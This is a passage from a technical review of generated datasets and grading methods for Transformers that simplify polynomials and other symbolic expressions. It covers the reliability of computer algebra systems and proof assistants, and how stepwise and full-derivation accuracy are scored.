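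The last expression becomes the problem. To reverse each step, the program tries every identity on every term and keeps the move that restores the previous expression. With two terms and three identities, there are only six moves to try. Applying reflection to Li₂(1 + x) undoes the last move. Applying duplication to Li₂(−x) then produces 2Li₂(x) − Li₂(x²), and the second term cancels with the Li₂(x²) already in the expression.

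Shih generated 100,000 such problems, each with up to seven scrambling moves, and trained a small Transformer to predict the stored move at each point. The network only chooses an identity and a term, and ordinary software carries out the algebra. The network therefore can't make algebraic mistakes, unlike the models of Agarwal and colleagues, which must write the next line themselves.

The dilogarithm test problems came from earlier work by Dersy, Schwartz and Zhang, who scrambled expressions up to ten times. The network made all but 6 of 4,737 expressions at least as simple as the unscrambled original, a solve rate of 99.9%. Dersy and colleagues' own network, which writes the simplified expression in one go, failed on 399 of the same expressions. Shih's other task was to simplify scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate the probabilities of outcomes when particles collide.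 The solve rates were 99.9% with four particles, 99.6% with five and 99.4% with six. For these problems, the software also let the network back up and try another move when it got stuck.

The stored path is the scrambling in reverse, so it retraces any detours. On dilogarithm problems, the network's solutions averaged 0.90 times the length of the scrambling when there were two scrambling moves, and 0.80 times when there were ten. A grader that accepted only the stored path would mark these shorter solutions wrong.

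Another complication with amplitudes is that an average of about 6.2 different moves undo the same scrambling step. On the four-particle problems, the solve rate was 73% when training treated only one of these moves as correct, and 98% when it gave them all equal credit. The polynomial generator avoids this ambiguity by fixing the order of the steps.

Scrambling also gives little control over difficulty. Shih excluded 128 of Dersy and colleagues' 5,000 test expressions because they had no more terms than their simple versions. Every problem is a few moves at most from a short expression, which may not be true of expressions that physicists want to simplify.

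To find out whether this matters, Shih tested the system on 103 five-particle amplitudes calculated with Feynman diagrams, the standard method. They had between 8 and 228 terms, many more than the scrambled problems had. The system simplified all 103 to the known one-term formula, so training on scrambled data did transfer to naturally occurring expressions. But it relied on a separate network to group terms that were likely to simplify together, and 86 of the expressions also required a search through many possible sequences of moves. Because all 103 simplify to the same formula, they cover only a small part of what physicists encounter.

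### Toolkits for writing generators

*CALT* leaves the choice between these methods to the user, who writes a function that returns a random problem and its solution. The library calls the function many times in parallel to build a dataset. It also provides code to tokenize expressions and train a Transformer.

The solution can include intermediate steps. To multiply x + 1, x + 2 and x + 3, for example, the function could return only the final product or all of the partial products:

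x + 1, then x² + 3x + 2, then x³ + 6x² + 11x + 6.

Partial products like these are the intermediate steps that made products modulo 7 much easier for the network. The user can create step-by-step data with very little code, but the library doesn't ensure that the steps are unique or that the problems are varied. Agarwal and colleagues had to work out how to do both for their polynomials.

One of the examples in *CALT* shows how much can depend on the user's function. The task is to factor a whole number into primes, and the function works backwards by multiplying between two and five different primes below 100. One such product is

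13 × 37 × 43 × 59 × 89 = 108,606,433.

Each number is a product of two to five different primes below 100, so 12 (2 × 2 × 3) and 202 (2 × 101) can't appear. The 25 primes below 100 form 68,380 such products, fewer than the 100,000 training examples. If the function chooses both the number of primes and the primes themselves uniformly, about 81% of test problems will also occur in the training data by chance. The paper mentions no step to remove these repetitions. The network factored 74.5% of the test numbers correctly, which it could have done largely from memory.

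### Problems that fast generators leave out

A careful user can avoid the repetitions in the factoring example, but some gaps are unavoidable. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) prove in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* that no fast generator can produce all instances of an NP-hard yes-or-no problem with the correct answers. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof assumes that NP ≠ coNP, a widely accepted conjecture which implies that for NP-hard problems, some "no" answers have no short proof.

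The random choices a generator makes while building a problem are a short proof of its answer, since anyone can rerun the generator with the same choices and get the same result. If a fast generator could reach every "no" instance, every "no" answer would have a short proof, which would contradict the conjecture. The instances a generator does reach form an easier problem than the original.

Yehuda and colleagues also give a practical example, in which a network decides whether the results of one database query always include those of another. They solved a small set of problems with a theorem prover and made 99 variants of each by rewriting the queries in ways that preserve the answer, much as Shih scrambles expressions. The network was right on 94.2% of new problems made in the same way. Its accuracy was lower on a complete set of 537 million pairs of small queries, even though always answering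 "no" would have been right for more than 90% of them, and lower still on a balanced set of larger queries.

The theorem does not affect the polynomial simplification data, because the generator can solve every problem directly within its size limits. It may matter for Lee and colleagues' task, since decomposing polynomials in several variables is NP-hard.

Test problems from an independent source can reveal such gaps. Shafiq and colleagues point to a collection of more than 72,000 integration problems made for Rubi, a program that integrates by applying rules. They also describe a network by Barket and colleagues that chooses between the integration methods of the computer algebra system Maple. Barket and colleagues trained it on generated integrals, including Lample and Charton's, but it had trouble generalising to the problems that Maple's developers use to check their software.

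## How far the steps are guaranteed to be correct

All of these generators depend on computer algebra software to get the mathematics right. Agarwal and colleagues address this in one sentence of an appendix, writing that SymPy lets them ensure that every expression is correct and every step is valid.

A step is correct by construction if the generator produced it with a sound rule, meaning one that never derives a false statement from true ones. A checker can also test a finished step without knowing how it was produced. Agarwal and colleagues rely on construction for their reference lines, but a model's lines come from no known rule, so they can only be verified with a checker.

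For polynomials, constructing each step from a valid rule is a strong guarantee that the step is correct. The generator needs only the ordinary laws of arithmetic, such as a(b + c) = ab + ac, which hold for all values of the variables. The remaining risk is that the program applies them wrongly, for example by turning (3x)(4x) into 12x instead of 12x². A check after generation would catch this unless the checker has the same mistake. If the generator and the checker both call the same SymPy function to expand brackets, a bug in that function could make both wrong in the same way.

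### Checking polynomials

Equality of polynomials is decidable, which means that some procedure always finishes and always gives the right answer. The procedure is to expand both expressions, collect like terms and compare the normal forms. Suppose a model simplifies

(2x + 3x)(x + y + 3y) + (3x)(2y + 2)(2) + (2y)(x + 3)

and writes 5x² + 32xy + 12x + 6y. The normal form contains 34xy, so the difference is 2xy and the model is wrong. Expansion is quick for this dataset, since even in NO BACKTRACK a multiplied-out product has at most 27 terms. In general it can be very slow. The product of (1 + x₁), (1 + x₂) and so on up to (1 + x₃₀) has 2³⁰ terms, more than a billion.

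It is often faster to substitute numbers. At x = 2 and y = 3, the original polynomial above equals 140 + 96 + 30 = 266 and the model's answer equals 254, so they can't be the same polynomial. If the two values had matched, it could have been a coincidence, but the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits how likely that is. Take a nonzero polynomial of degree d and draw a value for each variable, independently and uniformly, from a finite set S of numbers. The probability that the polynomial equals zero at that point is at most

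d/|S|,

where |S| is the number of elements in S. To compare two expressions, a grader applies this to their difference. In the example, the difference is 2xy, which has degree 2. If x and y are random whole numbers from 0 to 999, the bound is 2/1000, or 0.2%. The exact probability is 0.1999%, because 2xy is zero only when x or y is zero.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of variables or the size of the coefficients. In Agarwal and colleagues' settings, the polynomials have a maximum degree of between 6 and 12. With a million possible values for each variable, two different polynomials of degree 12 or less agree at a random point with a probability of at most 12 in a million. The probability that they agree at both of two independent random points is at most about 1 in 7 billion. With one variable, the grader can be certain. A nonzero polynomial of degree 12 or less has at most 12 roots,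 so two such polynomials that agree at 13 different points are identical. The grader must use the degree of what the model wrote, which could be higher than 12 if the model wrote a term like x⁴⁰ by mistake.

Substitution needs only whole-number arithmetic, so it can also test a generator's output without relying on SymPy's expansion. Agarwal and colleagues instead use SymPy's equivalence check to compare the model's line with the reference line.

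Both methods test only for equality. All the lines of a polynomial derivation are equal to one another, so an equivalence check can't show whether a line is the correct next step. It also ignores the order of terms, so the misordered last line of Agarwal and colleagues' worked example would pass.

### Expressions with no general test

In 1968, Daniel Richardson proved that no such procedure exists for some other kinds of expression. His theorem covers expressions built from rational numbers, π, ln 2 and a variable x, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values, which may be nested. No algorithm can decide for every such expression whether it is zero for all real x. Therefore, no algorithm can decide whether any two of these expressions are equal, since they are equal exactly when their difference is zero.

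Random substitution is less reliable here too. The Schwartz–Zippel bound works because a nonzero polynomial can be zero at only a limited number of points of S. But sin(πx) is zero at every whole number, and |x| − x is zero at every positive number. A grader who tried only positive whole numbers would always wrongly conclude that both are zero everywhere.

The theorem rules out a method that always works, but a method can still usually work. SymPy's tutorial recommends testing whether two expressions are equal by simplifying their difference, and describes this as reliable for most common expressions but "not infallible". If the difference simplifies to zero, the expressions are equal, as long as SymPy made no invalid simplification. If the difference doesn't simplify to zero, the expressions may be different, or SymPy may have failed to find the identity that shows they are equal.

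SymPy's `equals` method helps somewhat by evaluating expressions numerically at random points. According to the *Development Tips* page on the SymPy developers' wiki, `equals(0)` returns False if an expression is not zero and None if SymPy can't decide. A grader that counts None as wrong will reject some correct steps, making the model's score too low.

Software can also mistake a nonzero expression for zero. Wolfram's documentation for Mathematica includes an example in which the zero test makes this error on an expression that differs from zero by 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. For explicit algebraic numbers, such as √2 + √3, users can choose an exact method whose answers are provably correct.

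Equation solvers rely on the same kind of test. Another of Wolfram's examples is the equation

2 log(2) x² − log(4) x² + x − 1 = 0.

Since 2 log(2) = log(4), the x² terms cancel and the solution is x = 1. A program that didn't detect this would apply the quadratic formula and divide by zero. Wolfram's equation solvers run zero tests automatically, so a step that solves an equation may depend on a test the user never sees.

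### Conditions missing from the written steps

Many operations are correct only under conditions that don't appear in the output. A generator that stores derivations as text can lose these conditions, and a model trained on the text can't recover them.

Integration constants are a simple example. In a message on the SymPy mailing list (2021), a user pointed out that SymPy gives the integral of eˣcos(x) as ½eˣsin(x) + ½eˣcos(x), with no constant. The reply quoted SymPy's documentation, which tells users to add the constant themselves. This does little harm to a single integral, but in a derivation it can produce a contradiction:

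| Line | Equation | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q(x) = x + 3 | premise |
| 2 | d/dx Q(x) = 1 | differentiate line 1 |
| 3 | Q(x) = x | integrate line 2 without a constant |
| 4 | 0 = 3 | subtract line 3 from line 1 |

Meadows and colleagues use both differentiation and integration in their generator, so they need to guard against errors with constants of integration, and their validity checks include some for integration. These constants also complicate grading. Both sin²(x) and −cos²(x) are correct integrals of 2 sin(x) cos(x), but they differ by 1, so an ordinary equivalence check against one would reject the other. A grader can avoid this by comparing their derivatives.

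Other conditions concern the values a variable may take. SymPy treats a variable as a complex number unless the user declares otherwise (SymPy's *Best Practices* guide). In an example from Cook's (2026) *Simplifying expressions in SymPy*, SymPy does not merge √(x − 1)√(x + 1) into √(x² − 1). The two expressions differ at x = −2, where the first equals i√3 × i = −√3 and the second equals √3. When Cook declared x to be real and nonnegative, SymPy merged the roots.

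SymPy was right in both cases. *SymPy's Architecture*, from Brown University, explains that the user sets such assumptions when creating a symbol. But the printed expression shows only x. If a generator declared its variables nonnegative, its data could contain this merging step with no sign that the step fails for some negative numbers.

Division requires the divisor not to be zero. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, discuss the formula

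∫xⁿ dx = xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1),

which breaks down at n = −1. If the user sets n = −1 before integrating, the answer is ln(x), but if the user integrates first, the answer contains a division by zero. *Sympy vs Sage integration routines*, an old comparison on SymPy's wiki, shows SymPy returning the formula without any condition. Sage, another free computer algebra system, first asked the user whether the denominator was zero.

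Sarma and Hay also show a solver returning x = 1 for an equation that is undefined at that point, because the software simplified a fraction before solving. For instance, cancelling reduces (x² − 2x + 1)/(x − 1) = 0 to x − 1 = 0, which gives x = 1, but the original fraction is 0/0 there.

Division can also remove a solution. Dividing x² = 3x by x gives x = 3 and loses x = 0. The answer x = 3 still passes if a grader substitutes it into the original equation. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) makes the general point that substitution can confirm proposed solutions but can't show that none is missing.

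An antiderivative can pass the derivative check and still give a wrong definite integral. The University of British Columbia's *Advice* on errors in symbolic integration describes such a case in Maple 6, as of January 2000. The function t/(2 − cos²(t²)) is positive for all positive t, so its integral from 0 to 2 must be positive. Maple found a formula with the correct derivative but gave the integral as −0.749 instead of about 1.47.

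The cause is a wrong choice of branch. An inverse function such as arctan returns only one of the many angles with the same tangent, but a continuous antiderivative may need different choices in different places. Maple's formula contains the arctan of a multiple of tan(t²/2), and tan(t²/2) switches from very large positive to very large negative values at t² = π, or t ≈ 1.77. The formula therefore has a jump between 0 and 2, and the difference between its values at 0 and 2 includes that jump.

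A bug report for the free computer algebra system Maxima, *#3295 Incorrect integral of rational expression of trigonometric function* (2017), describes a similar error. Maxima gave 23/24 for an integral from 0 to 1 that should have been 1/4. One contributor blamed a jump in the antiderivative at x = ½. Another doubted that this was the whole explanation, because Maxima also gave 23/24 for the integral from 0 to ½, which should have been 1/8.

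### Errors in the software itself

Computer algebra systems can also make errors unrelated to hidden conditions. In *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems*, Durán, Pérez and Varona (2013) describe searching for counterexamples to their own conjectures. One of them found apparent counterexamples with Mathematica, but another, using Maple, found that they were not counterexamples. Mathematica then produced apparent counterexamples to a theorem from 1961, and gave different outputs for the same input.

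They traced the problem to determinants of matrices with very large whole numbers. For one 14 × 14 matrix, Mathematica gave about −3.26 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ the first time and −8.16 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ the second. Maple and Sage both gave about 1.95 × 10⁹⁷⁶². Rounding couldn't explain the difference, because the calculation used only whole numbers. The error affected Mathematica from version 8, released in 2010, to the version current in 2013.

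Durán and colleagues complained that nobody outside the company can inspect the code of commercial systems. Demeyer, Stein and Whitcher (2016) replied in *Beyond the black box* by arguing for open-source software, but they traced the history of a bug in Sage and acknowledged that such software has errors too. Errors reported in SymPy's *Issues* list in May 2024 include a wrong integral of sin²(a(x + π)), which the developers have since fixed, and a sum of two matrix norms whose derivative SymPy wrongly gave as 0.

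Sometimes the software only fails to find an answer. *AlphaIntegrator* (2024), in which a Transformer chooses the steps of an integration, used the model's successes to look for weaknesses in SymPy. It found that SymPy couldn't integrate some fairly simple functions, such as x cosh(x), and the researchers reported these failures to SymPy's developers. Such failures limit which problems a generator can solve, but they don't put false steps into the data.

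Researchers can catch some errors by comparing two independent systems, as Durán and colleagues did, or by starting with problems whose answers they know. In *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), starting with known answers revealed that a routine in a computer algebra library failed on the library's own documented examples. Without this test, the researchers would have attributed the failure to the mathematics instead of the software.

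None of the errors described here involves expanding a polynomial with small whole-number coefficients. The matrix that exposed the Mathematica error had entries with more than 1,400 digits, while the highest coefficient limit in Agarwal and colleagues' data is 10,125. The risk of such errors is greater in Meadows and colleagues' derivations, whose operators include integration, division and powers.

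### How a proof assistant differs

*SymPy* reports that more than 500 people had contributed to the library by 2017. SymPy returns an expression without a proof, so anyone who accepts a result has to trust all the code that produced it. Sarma and Hay describe computer algebra systems as large collections of algorithms behind a single interface. The algorithms don't always treat an expression in the same way, so a solver can accept x = 1 after a simplifier has removed the part of the expression that ruled it out.

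A proof assistant such as Lean separates finding a proof from checking it. The user states a theorem in a formal language, and a person or a program supplies the proof. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks every inference against a fixed set of logical rules. The programs that search for proofs can be large and contain bugs, because the kernel rejects any proof that breaks the rules.

Lean's `ring` command proves polynomial identities. It brings both sides into a normal form, much as a computer algebra library would, but it also constructs a proof for the kernel to check. A bug in `ring` could prevent it from proving a true identity, but a correct kernel would reject any proof of a false one. Lean also requires users to state conditions, so a theorem that √(t²) = t has to include the assumption that t is not negative.

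Rebuilding computer algebra on this basis would take a lot of work. Sarma and Hay estimate that existing systems took many hundreds of person-years to build. They describe an attempt to combine the proof assistant Isabelle with Maple, using the theorem that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards. Isabelle handled the proof by induction, and Maple expanded (x + 1)⁵. Neither could complete the proof alone. But if Isabelle accepts Maple's expansion without a proof, the theorem is only as reliable as Maple. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk avoided this weakness by building a computer algebra system inside a proof assistant, which proves that each simplification is correct.

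The kernel doesn't check whether a theorem expresses what its author meant. Yin points out that when a language model writes the formal statement as well as the proof, the statement may be wrong or leave out cases. Someone who wanted all solutions of x² = 3x could get a valid proof that only shows 3 is a solution. This is less of a problem for generated algebra, which is already in formal notation, than for problems that first have to be translated from ordinary language.

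### References written by people

Many reasoning datasets use derivations written by people. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) tested derivations from P-FOLIO, a collection of short logic problems in plain English. Each problem gives its premises and conclusion in both English and formal logic. The human-written steps are only in English, but each cites the premises or earlier steps it relies on.

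Ansari and Liza used the language model o3-mini to translate every step into formal logic. They then used Z3, a program that tests whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once, to check whether a step could be false while its named premises were true. If that was impossible, the step followed from those premises. A derivation passed if every step followed from its named premises and the derivation reached the required conclusion.

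Only 202 of the 386 derivations (52.3%) passed. Z3 checked 1,305 steps, of which 230 failed. Ansari and Liza retested the failed steps with all the problem's original premises and examined by hand those that still failed.

| Reason for the failure | Steps |
|---|---|
| The step follows from the full premises, but not from the ones it names | 191 |
| The person's reasoning was wrong | 21 |
| The language model mistranslated the step | 11 |
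| The dataset's formal version of a premise was wrong | 7 |

In one of the 191 cases, the writer concluded that a German politician had belonged to two parliaments, and named the premise about the parliaments but not the premise that the man was a German politician. One of the 21 reasoning errors was more serious. One premise was that a song did not have all three of certain properties. The writer concluded that the song was not from the 12th century, which was one of the three, but that premise would also be true if the song lacked only one of the others.

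Ansari and Liza stress that the 52.3% pass rate does not measure how well people reason. They found human reasoning errors in only 21 of the 1,305 checked steps, or 1.6%. That figure could be too low, because they looked for such errors only among the failed steps, and a mistranslation can also make a bad step pass. They compared 50 passing steps with their translations and found that 46 translations were faithful, three were stronger than the original, and one changed its meaning.

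The formal versions of the problems were unreliable as well. Of the 763 problems with a definite answer and readable formal notation, Ansari and Liza excluded 354 before testing any derivations because the formal premises didn't support the dataset's answer.

Translation causes similar trouble in mathematics. In *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions* (2022), researchers tested published formulas by translating them into the languages of computer algebra systems. In one formula, their software treated the function f as a variable, so both the symbolic and the numerical test gave a false result. Most of the new problems they found in the library were missing or incorrect annotations of what symbols meant, rather than mathematical mistakes.

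Generated algebra avoids most of these difficulties. The program writes its steps in formal notation, so nobody has to translate them, and Meadows and colleagues' annotations record the inputs the program used. The comparison with P-FOLIO is uneven, since logic problems in English involve ambiguities that polynomials don't have. Still, when a model disagrees with a P-FOLIO reference, the reference may well be wrong. That is very unlikely in polynomial simplification, although the model's line may still be a valid step that the generator didn't choose.

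## Unique step sequences and the scoring of whole derivations

Agarwal and colleagues avoided nested sums and products so that each problem would have a single reference sequence, which makes whole derivations easier to grade. With nesting, there can be several sensible ways to start. Consider

((x + 1)(x + 2) + 3)(x + 4).

One student expanding ((x + 1)(x + 2) + 3)(x + 4) might simplify the inner expression first, which gives (x² + 3x + 5)(x + 4). Another might start by multiplying x + 4 into the outer brackets, which gives (x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 4) + 3(x + 4). Both end up with x³ + 7x² + 17x + 20, and both methods are equally correct.

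A generator could give every nested polynomial a unique sequence of steps by always simplifying the leftmost of the innermost brackets first, so Agarwal and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they write that such a sequence is "hard to define". But the derivations would differ in structure from problem to problem, with additions before some multiplications and after others. In a sum of products, facsteps always come before mulsteps and mulsteps before sumsteps, so it is easy to tell which kind of step a model got wrong.

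### One endpoint, many paths

Both students above reach the same normal form because the rules they use terminate and are confluent. A set of rules terminates if nobody can apply them forever. It is confluent if two people who start from the same expression and apply different rules can always reach a common expression by applying more rules. In general, a normal form is an expression to which no rule applies. *Partial monoids* (2010) explains that termination guarantees every expression at least one normal form, and confluence guarantees at most one.

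Termination is not enough by itself. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021), a textbook, points out that an expression can have several normal forms even if every sequence of steps ends. Take these three rules:

- 1·a becomes a.
- a⁻¹·a becomes 1.
- (a·b)·c becomes a·(b·c).

Simplifying the bracket in (a⁻¹·a)·b gives 1·b and then b. Moving the brackets first gives a⁻¹·(a·b), and none of the rules applies to that. The two results are equal, but we can't show that with these rules.

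Reordering causes the opposite problem. A rule that turns a + b into b + a never stops, since it can always turn the result back, as *On Equivalence Checking for Orthocomplemented Bisemilattices in Log-Linear Time* (2021) notes. But simplification needs some reordering, because turning 2x + y + 3x into 5x + y requires bringing the x terms together. *Free polynomial strong bimonoids* (2025), which studies a more general kind of polynomial, uses the standard solution of treating expressions as the same if they differ only in the order or grouping of their terms, so its normal forms are unique except for order. Agarwal and colleagues also sort the terms, which leaves a single way to write the answer.

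COARSE derivations have both properties. Every step finishes one piece of work and creates no new work, so the derivation must end. Two steps available at the same time change different products, so doing both gives the same line in either order. According to *Partial monoids*, checking such single-step choices is enough when the rules terminate. Every starting polynomial therefore has exactly one normal form.

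However, this argument depends on there being choices. Confluence allows paths to split as long as they can meet again, so the generator also needs a fixed order of steps to produce a unique path. The three types of step already come in a fixed order, and Agarwal and colleagues' worked example applies the steps within each type from left to right.

The partial products in *CALT* determine the sequence of steps in a similar way. For (x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 3), the second line must be x² + 3x + 2. A student who multiplied the last two factors first would write x² + 5x + 6 there but reach the same final product.

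### Counting the valid orders

The table shows two derivations that start from

(x + 2x)(x + 1) + (2y + y)(y + 4).

One follows the reference order. The other finishes the first product before starting on the second, as many students would.

| Line | Reference order | One product at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3x)(x + 1) + (2y + y)(y + 4) | (3x)(x + 1) + (2y + y)(y + 4) |
| 2 | (3x)(x + 1) + (3y)(y + 4) | (3x² + 3x) + (2y + y)(y + 4) |
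| 3 | (3x² + 3x) + (3y)(y + 4) | (3x² + 3x) + (3y)(y + 4) |
| 4 | (3x² + 3x) + (3y² + 12y) | (3x² + 3x) + (3y² + 12y) |
| 5 | 3x² + 3x + 3y² + 12y | 3x² + 3x + 3y² + 12y |

The derivations differ only in line 2. A grader that compared each line with the reference would mark four of the student's five lines correct but reject the whole derivation, even though it contains no mistake.

There are six valid orders for this problem. In general, if there are p products and each needs a facstep and then a mulstep, the derivation has 2p steps before the final sum. These steps can come in (2p)! orders if nothing restricts them. In half of these orders, the mulstep for the first product comes before its facstep, which isn't allowed. The same is true of every other product, so the number of valid orders is

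(2p)!/2ᵖ.

This gives 6 orders for two products, 90 for three, 2,520 for four and 113,400 for five. The MEDIUM TERMS setting allows five products.

Many of these orders pass through the same lines. Before the final sum, each product is either untouched, tidied or multiplied out, so three products allow only 3³ = 27 different lines. The reference sequence contains seven of them, including the starting line.

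The formula gives the number of orders when every product needs tidying, but many don't. In the three-product example used earlier to show a COARSE derivation, only the first product needed a facstep. That derivation has four steps before the sum, with one restriction on their order, so there are 4!/2 = 12 valid orders.

FINER steps can make the number much larger. Suppose a polynomial has three products of three factors each, and all the factors are already tidy. In the COARSE version, the only choice is which product to multiply out first, second and third, so there are six orders. In the FINER version, each product needs two mulsteps, and these six mulsteps can alternate between products in 90 ways. In each product, there are also three choices of which two factors to multiply first, and at the end there are three choices of which two products to add first. Even if all the multiplication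 comes before any addition, this makes

90 × 3³ × 3 = 7,290

valid orders. Smaller steps show more of a model's working, but they also make a reference sequence more arbitrary.

A fixed order is only a small disadvantage for a model trained on reference sequences, because the model learns the order along with the algebra. A general language model would lose marks for not following a convention it had never been given. A fixed order also prevents the test from measuring whether a model can choose between several valid steps.

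In return, training has a single target for every input. Shih's results with scattering amplitudes, described earlier, show how damaging it can be to treat one of several valid moves as the only correct one. A unique next line also makes a model's confidence simple to measure. Agarwal and colleagues compare the probabilities of the model's two most likely outputs and usually count it as sure if the natural logarithm of their ratio is above 5, meaning the top output is more than 148 times as likely as the second. If two next lines were both correct, a good model might give each a probability of about one half, and this measure would wrongly count it as unsure.

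### Stepwise, full-proof and endpoint accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues use three main accuracy figures:

- Stepwise accuracy is the share of single steps that the model gets right.
- Full-proof accuracy is the share of derivations in which it gets every step right.
- Endpoint accuracy is the share of correct final answers from a separate model, which learns to go straight from the starting polynomial to the normal form.

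For one-variable polynomials in the default MEDIUM COEFF setting, with COARSE steps and prefix notation, these figures are 98.58%, 93.6% and 95.87%. The 98.58% comes from greedy decoding. With beam search, the same model's top candidate is right for only 86.6% of steps. Agarwal and colleagues found that greedy decoding usually works better than beam search on this task.

Full-proof accuracy gives no credit for a derivation with any wrong line. More recent work on polynomials also uses all-or-nothing scores. In one experiment in *Computational Algebra with Attention* (2025), a network receives between two and four polynomials with coefficients modulo 7 and writes their cumulative products, like the partial products in *CALT*. The success rate counts a problem only if the whole sequence is correct.

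Agarwal and colleagues measure stepwise and full-proof accuracy with teacher forcing. They give the model each line of the reference sequence and ask for the next one. If the model gets line 3 wrong, it still receives the correct line 3 when it writes line 4. (In training, teacher forcing usually means that the network predicts each token from the correct tokens before it.) The alternative is recursive generation, in which the model receives only the starting polynomial and continues from its own output until it reaches a normal form.

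Under teacher forcing, the model writes the last line from a correct list of multiplied-out products, so it only has to add them up. Last-line accuracy is therefore uninformative by itself, and the fair comparison with endpoint accuracy is full-proof accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues describe full-proof accuracy under teacher forcing as a lower bound on the accuracy of recursive generation. Greedy decoding always produces the same output from the same input, so a model that writes every reference line correctly under teacher forcing will write the same lines when it works from its own output. Recursive generation could score higher only if the model sometimes recovered from a mistake. For example, it might write 32xy instead of 34xy and later make an error that restored the missing 2xy. Agarwal and colleagues also tried recursive generation and found that the model did not recover from mistakes,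 so in practice the two figures should be almost the same.

This argument holds only if a line must be identical to the reference line to count as correct. Suppose a grader also accepts lines that are equal to the reference but written differently. Under teacher forcing, the model still receives the reference line before the next step. In recursive generation, it continues from its own line, which may resemble nothing in its training data. It could then fail on a derivation that it passed under teacher forcing, so the lower bound is not guaranteed.

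### How small errors add up

A model that gets 98.58% of its steps right still fails on more than 6% of derivations, because a derivation offers several chances to make a mistake. If errors are independent and the model gets each step right with probability q, it gets all n steps right with probability

qⁿ.

Setting 0.9858ⁿ equal to 0.936 gives n ≈ 4.6, so the two accuracy figures fit derivations of between four and five steps.

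The error counts give a more direct estimate of the average derivation length. Agarwal and colleagues report the percentage of errors in each type of step, both for the first error in a derivation and for all errors. These percentages fit a test set of 1,000 derivations with 64 failures and 68 wrong steps in total. If 68 steps are 1.42% of all steps, there were about 4,800 steps, or 4.8 per derivation. At that length, full-proof accuracy would be 93.4% if errors were independent, close to the actual 93.6%. At least 60 of the 64 failed derivations had only one wrong step.

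The table shows what would happen in longer derivations if errors stayed independent and the stepwise accuracy stayed the same.

| Stepwise accuracy | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 98.58% | 93% | 87% | 75% | 49% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

In their poster, Agarwal and colleagues also observe that longer derivations lead to lower full-proof accuracy.

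Errors aren't always independent, though. When Agarwal and colleagues tested a model trained on SMALL COEFF problems on the larger numbers of MEDIUM COEFF, it got 69.05% of the steps and 33.4% of the derivations right. If the errors had been independent over 4.8 steps, only about 17% of the derivations would have been correct. The wrong steps must have clustered in some derivations, probably those with the largest numbers. A full-proof score calculated from stepwise accuracy can therefore be far too low, so researchers need to measure both.

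Stepwise accuracy also depends on how finely the generator divides a derivation into steps. If a model gets one hard multiplication right 90% of the time and nine trivial steps right every time, its stepwise accuracy is 99%. Merging the trivial steps into the multiplication would lower stepwise accuracy to 90%, although the model would be no worse at algebra. Full-proof accuracy would be 90% in both cases. This makes it the safer measure for comparing COARSE and FINER models, although a model may find one kind of step easier to learn than the other.

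### What counts as a match

All these figures depend on what the grader accepts as a correct line. The grader could require the same symbols in the same order (exact match), allow terms and factors to change places (match up to reordering), or accept any expression with the same value (mathematical equality). The table applies these standards to five possible answers to the earlier three-product example, whose normal form is 5x² + 34xy + 12x + 6y.

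| Model's answer | Exact match | Up to reordering | Mathematical equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x² + 34xy + 12x + 6y | yes | yes | yes |
| 34xy + 5x² + 6y + 12x | no | yes | yes |
| 5x² + 32xy + 2xy + 12x + 6y | no | no | yes |
| (2x + 3x)(x + y + 3y) + (3x)(2y + 2)(2) + (2y)(x + 3) | no | no | yes |
| 5x² + 32xy + 12x + 6y | no | no | no |

The fourth answer is the original problem.

Teachers who mark mathematics by computer have to make the same choice. STACK is an online assessment system that uses the computer algebra system Maxima to mark students' work. STACK's *Equivalence answer tests* lists its tests roughly from strict to loose, and they include all three standards. The strictest checks whether two expressions have identical trees. The documentation advises teachers to test for explicit mathematical properties instead, because the result depends on how Maxima stores expressions.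 The test for equality up to reordering accepts b + a for a + b but not 2x for x + x. STACK's *Rules-based answer tests* recommends it for elementary algebra, where the form of the answer matters. Teachers most often use the loosest of the three, an equivalence check.

How much the choice matters depends on the problems. In *Learning to Compute Products of Polynomials with Transformers*, slides from a July 2026 talk, Song, Wang and Chen (2026) measured the same networks by all three standards. Each network read two polynomials and wrote their product in one go. The table gives the percentage of correct products for short polynomials in three variables, with a row for each way of writing the polynomials as tokens. A number like 36 could be a single token or two digits, and coefficients and exponents equal to 1 could be written or omitted.

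| Numbers | Ones | Exact match | Up to reordering | Mathematical equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole | left out | 65.54 | 97.85 | 98.27 |
| digits | left out | 76.55 | 99.07 | 99.48 |
| whole | written out | 72.88 | 94.00 | 94.40 |
| digits | written out | 77.07 | 96.83 | 97.23 |

In the first row, exact match counts the network's answer as wrong on about a third of the problems. Almost all of these products were right except for the order of their terms. Only about 0.4% of the outputs had the right value but differed in more than order, for example because the network hadn't collected like terms.

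The choice of standard also changes how the networks rank. The format that keeps numbers whole and leaves out the ones is the worst of the four by exact match but the second best by mathematical equality. When the ones are left out, splitting numbers into digits raises the exact-match score by 11 points but the share of mathematically correct products by only 1.2 points. Splitting therefore mostly helps the network put the terms in the right order and does little to improve how well it multiplies polynomials.

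For one-variable polynomials of degree 3, with whole numbers and the ones left out, all three standards gave the same score, 23.84%. The network apparently sorted terms by a single exponent correctly, so its errors were in the algebra. At degree 7, no product was correct by any standard.

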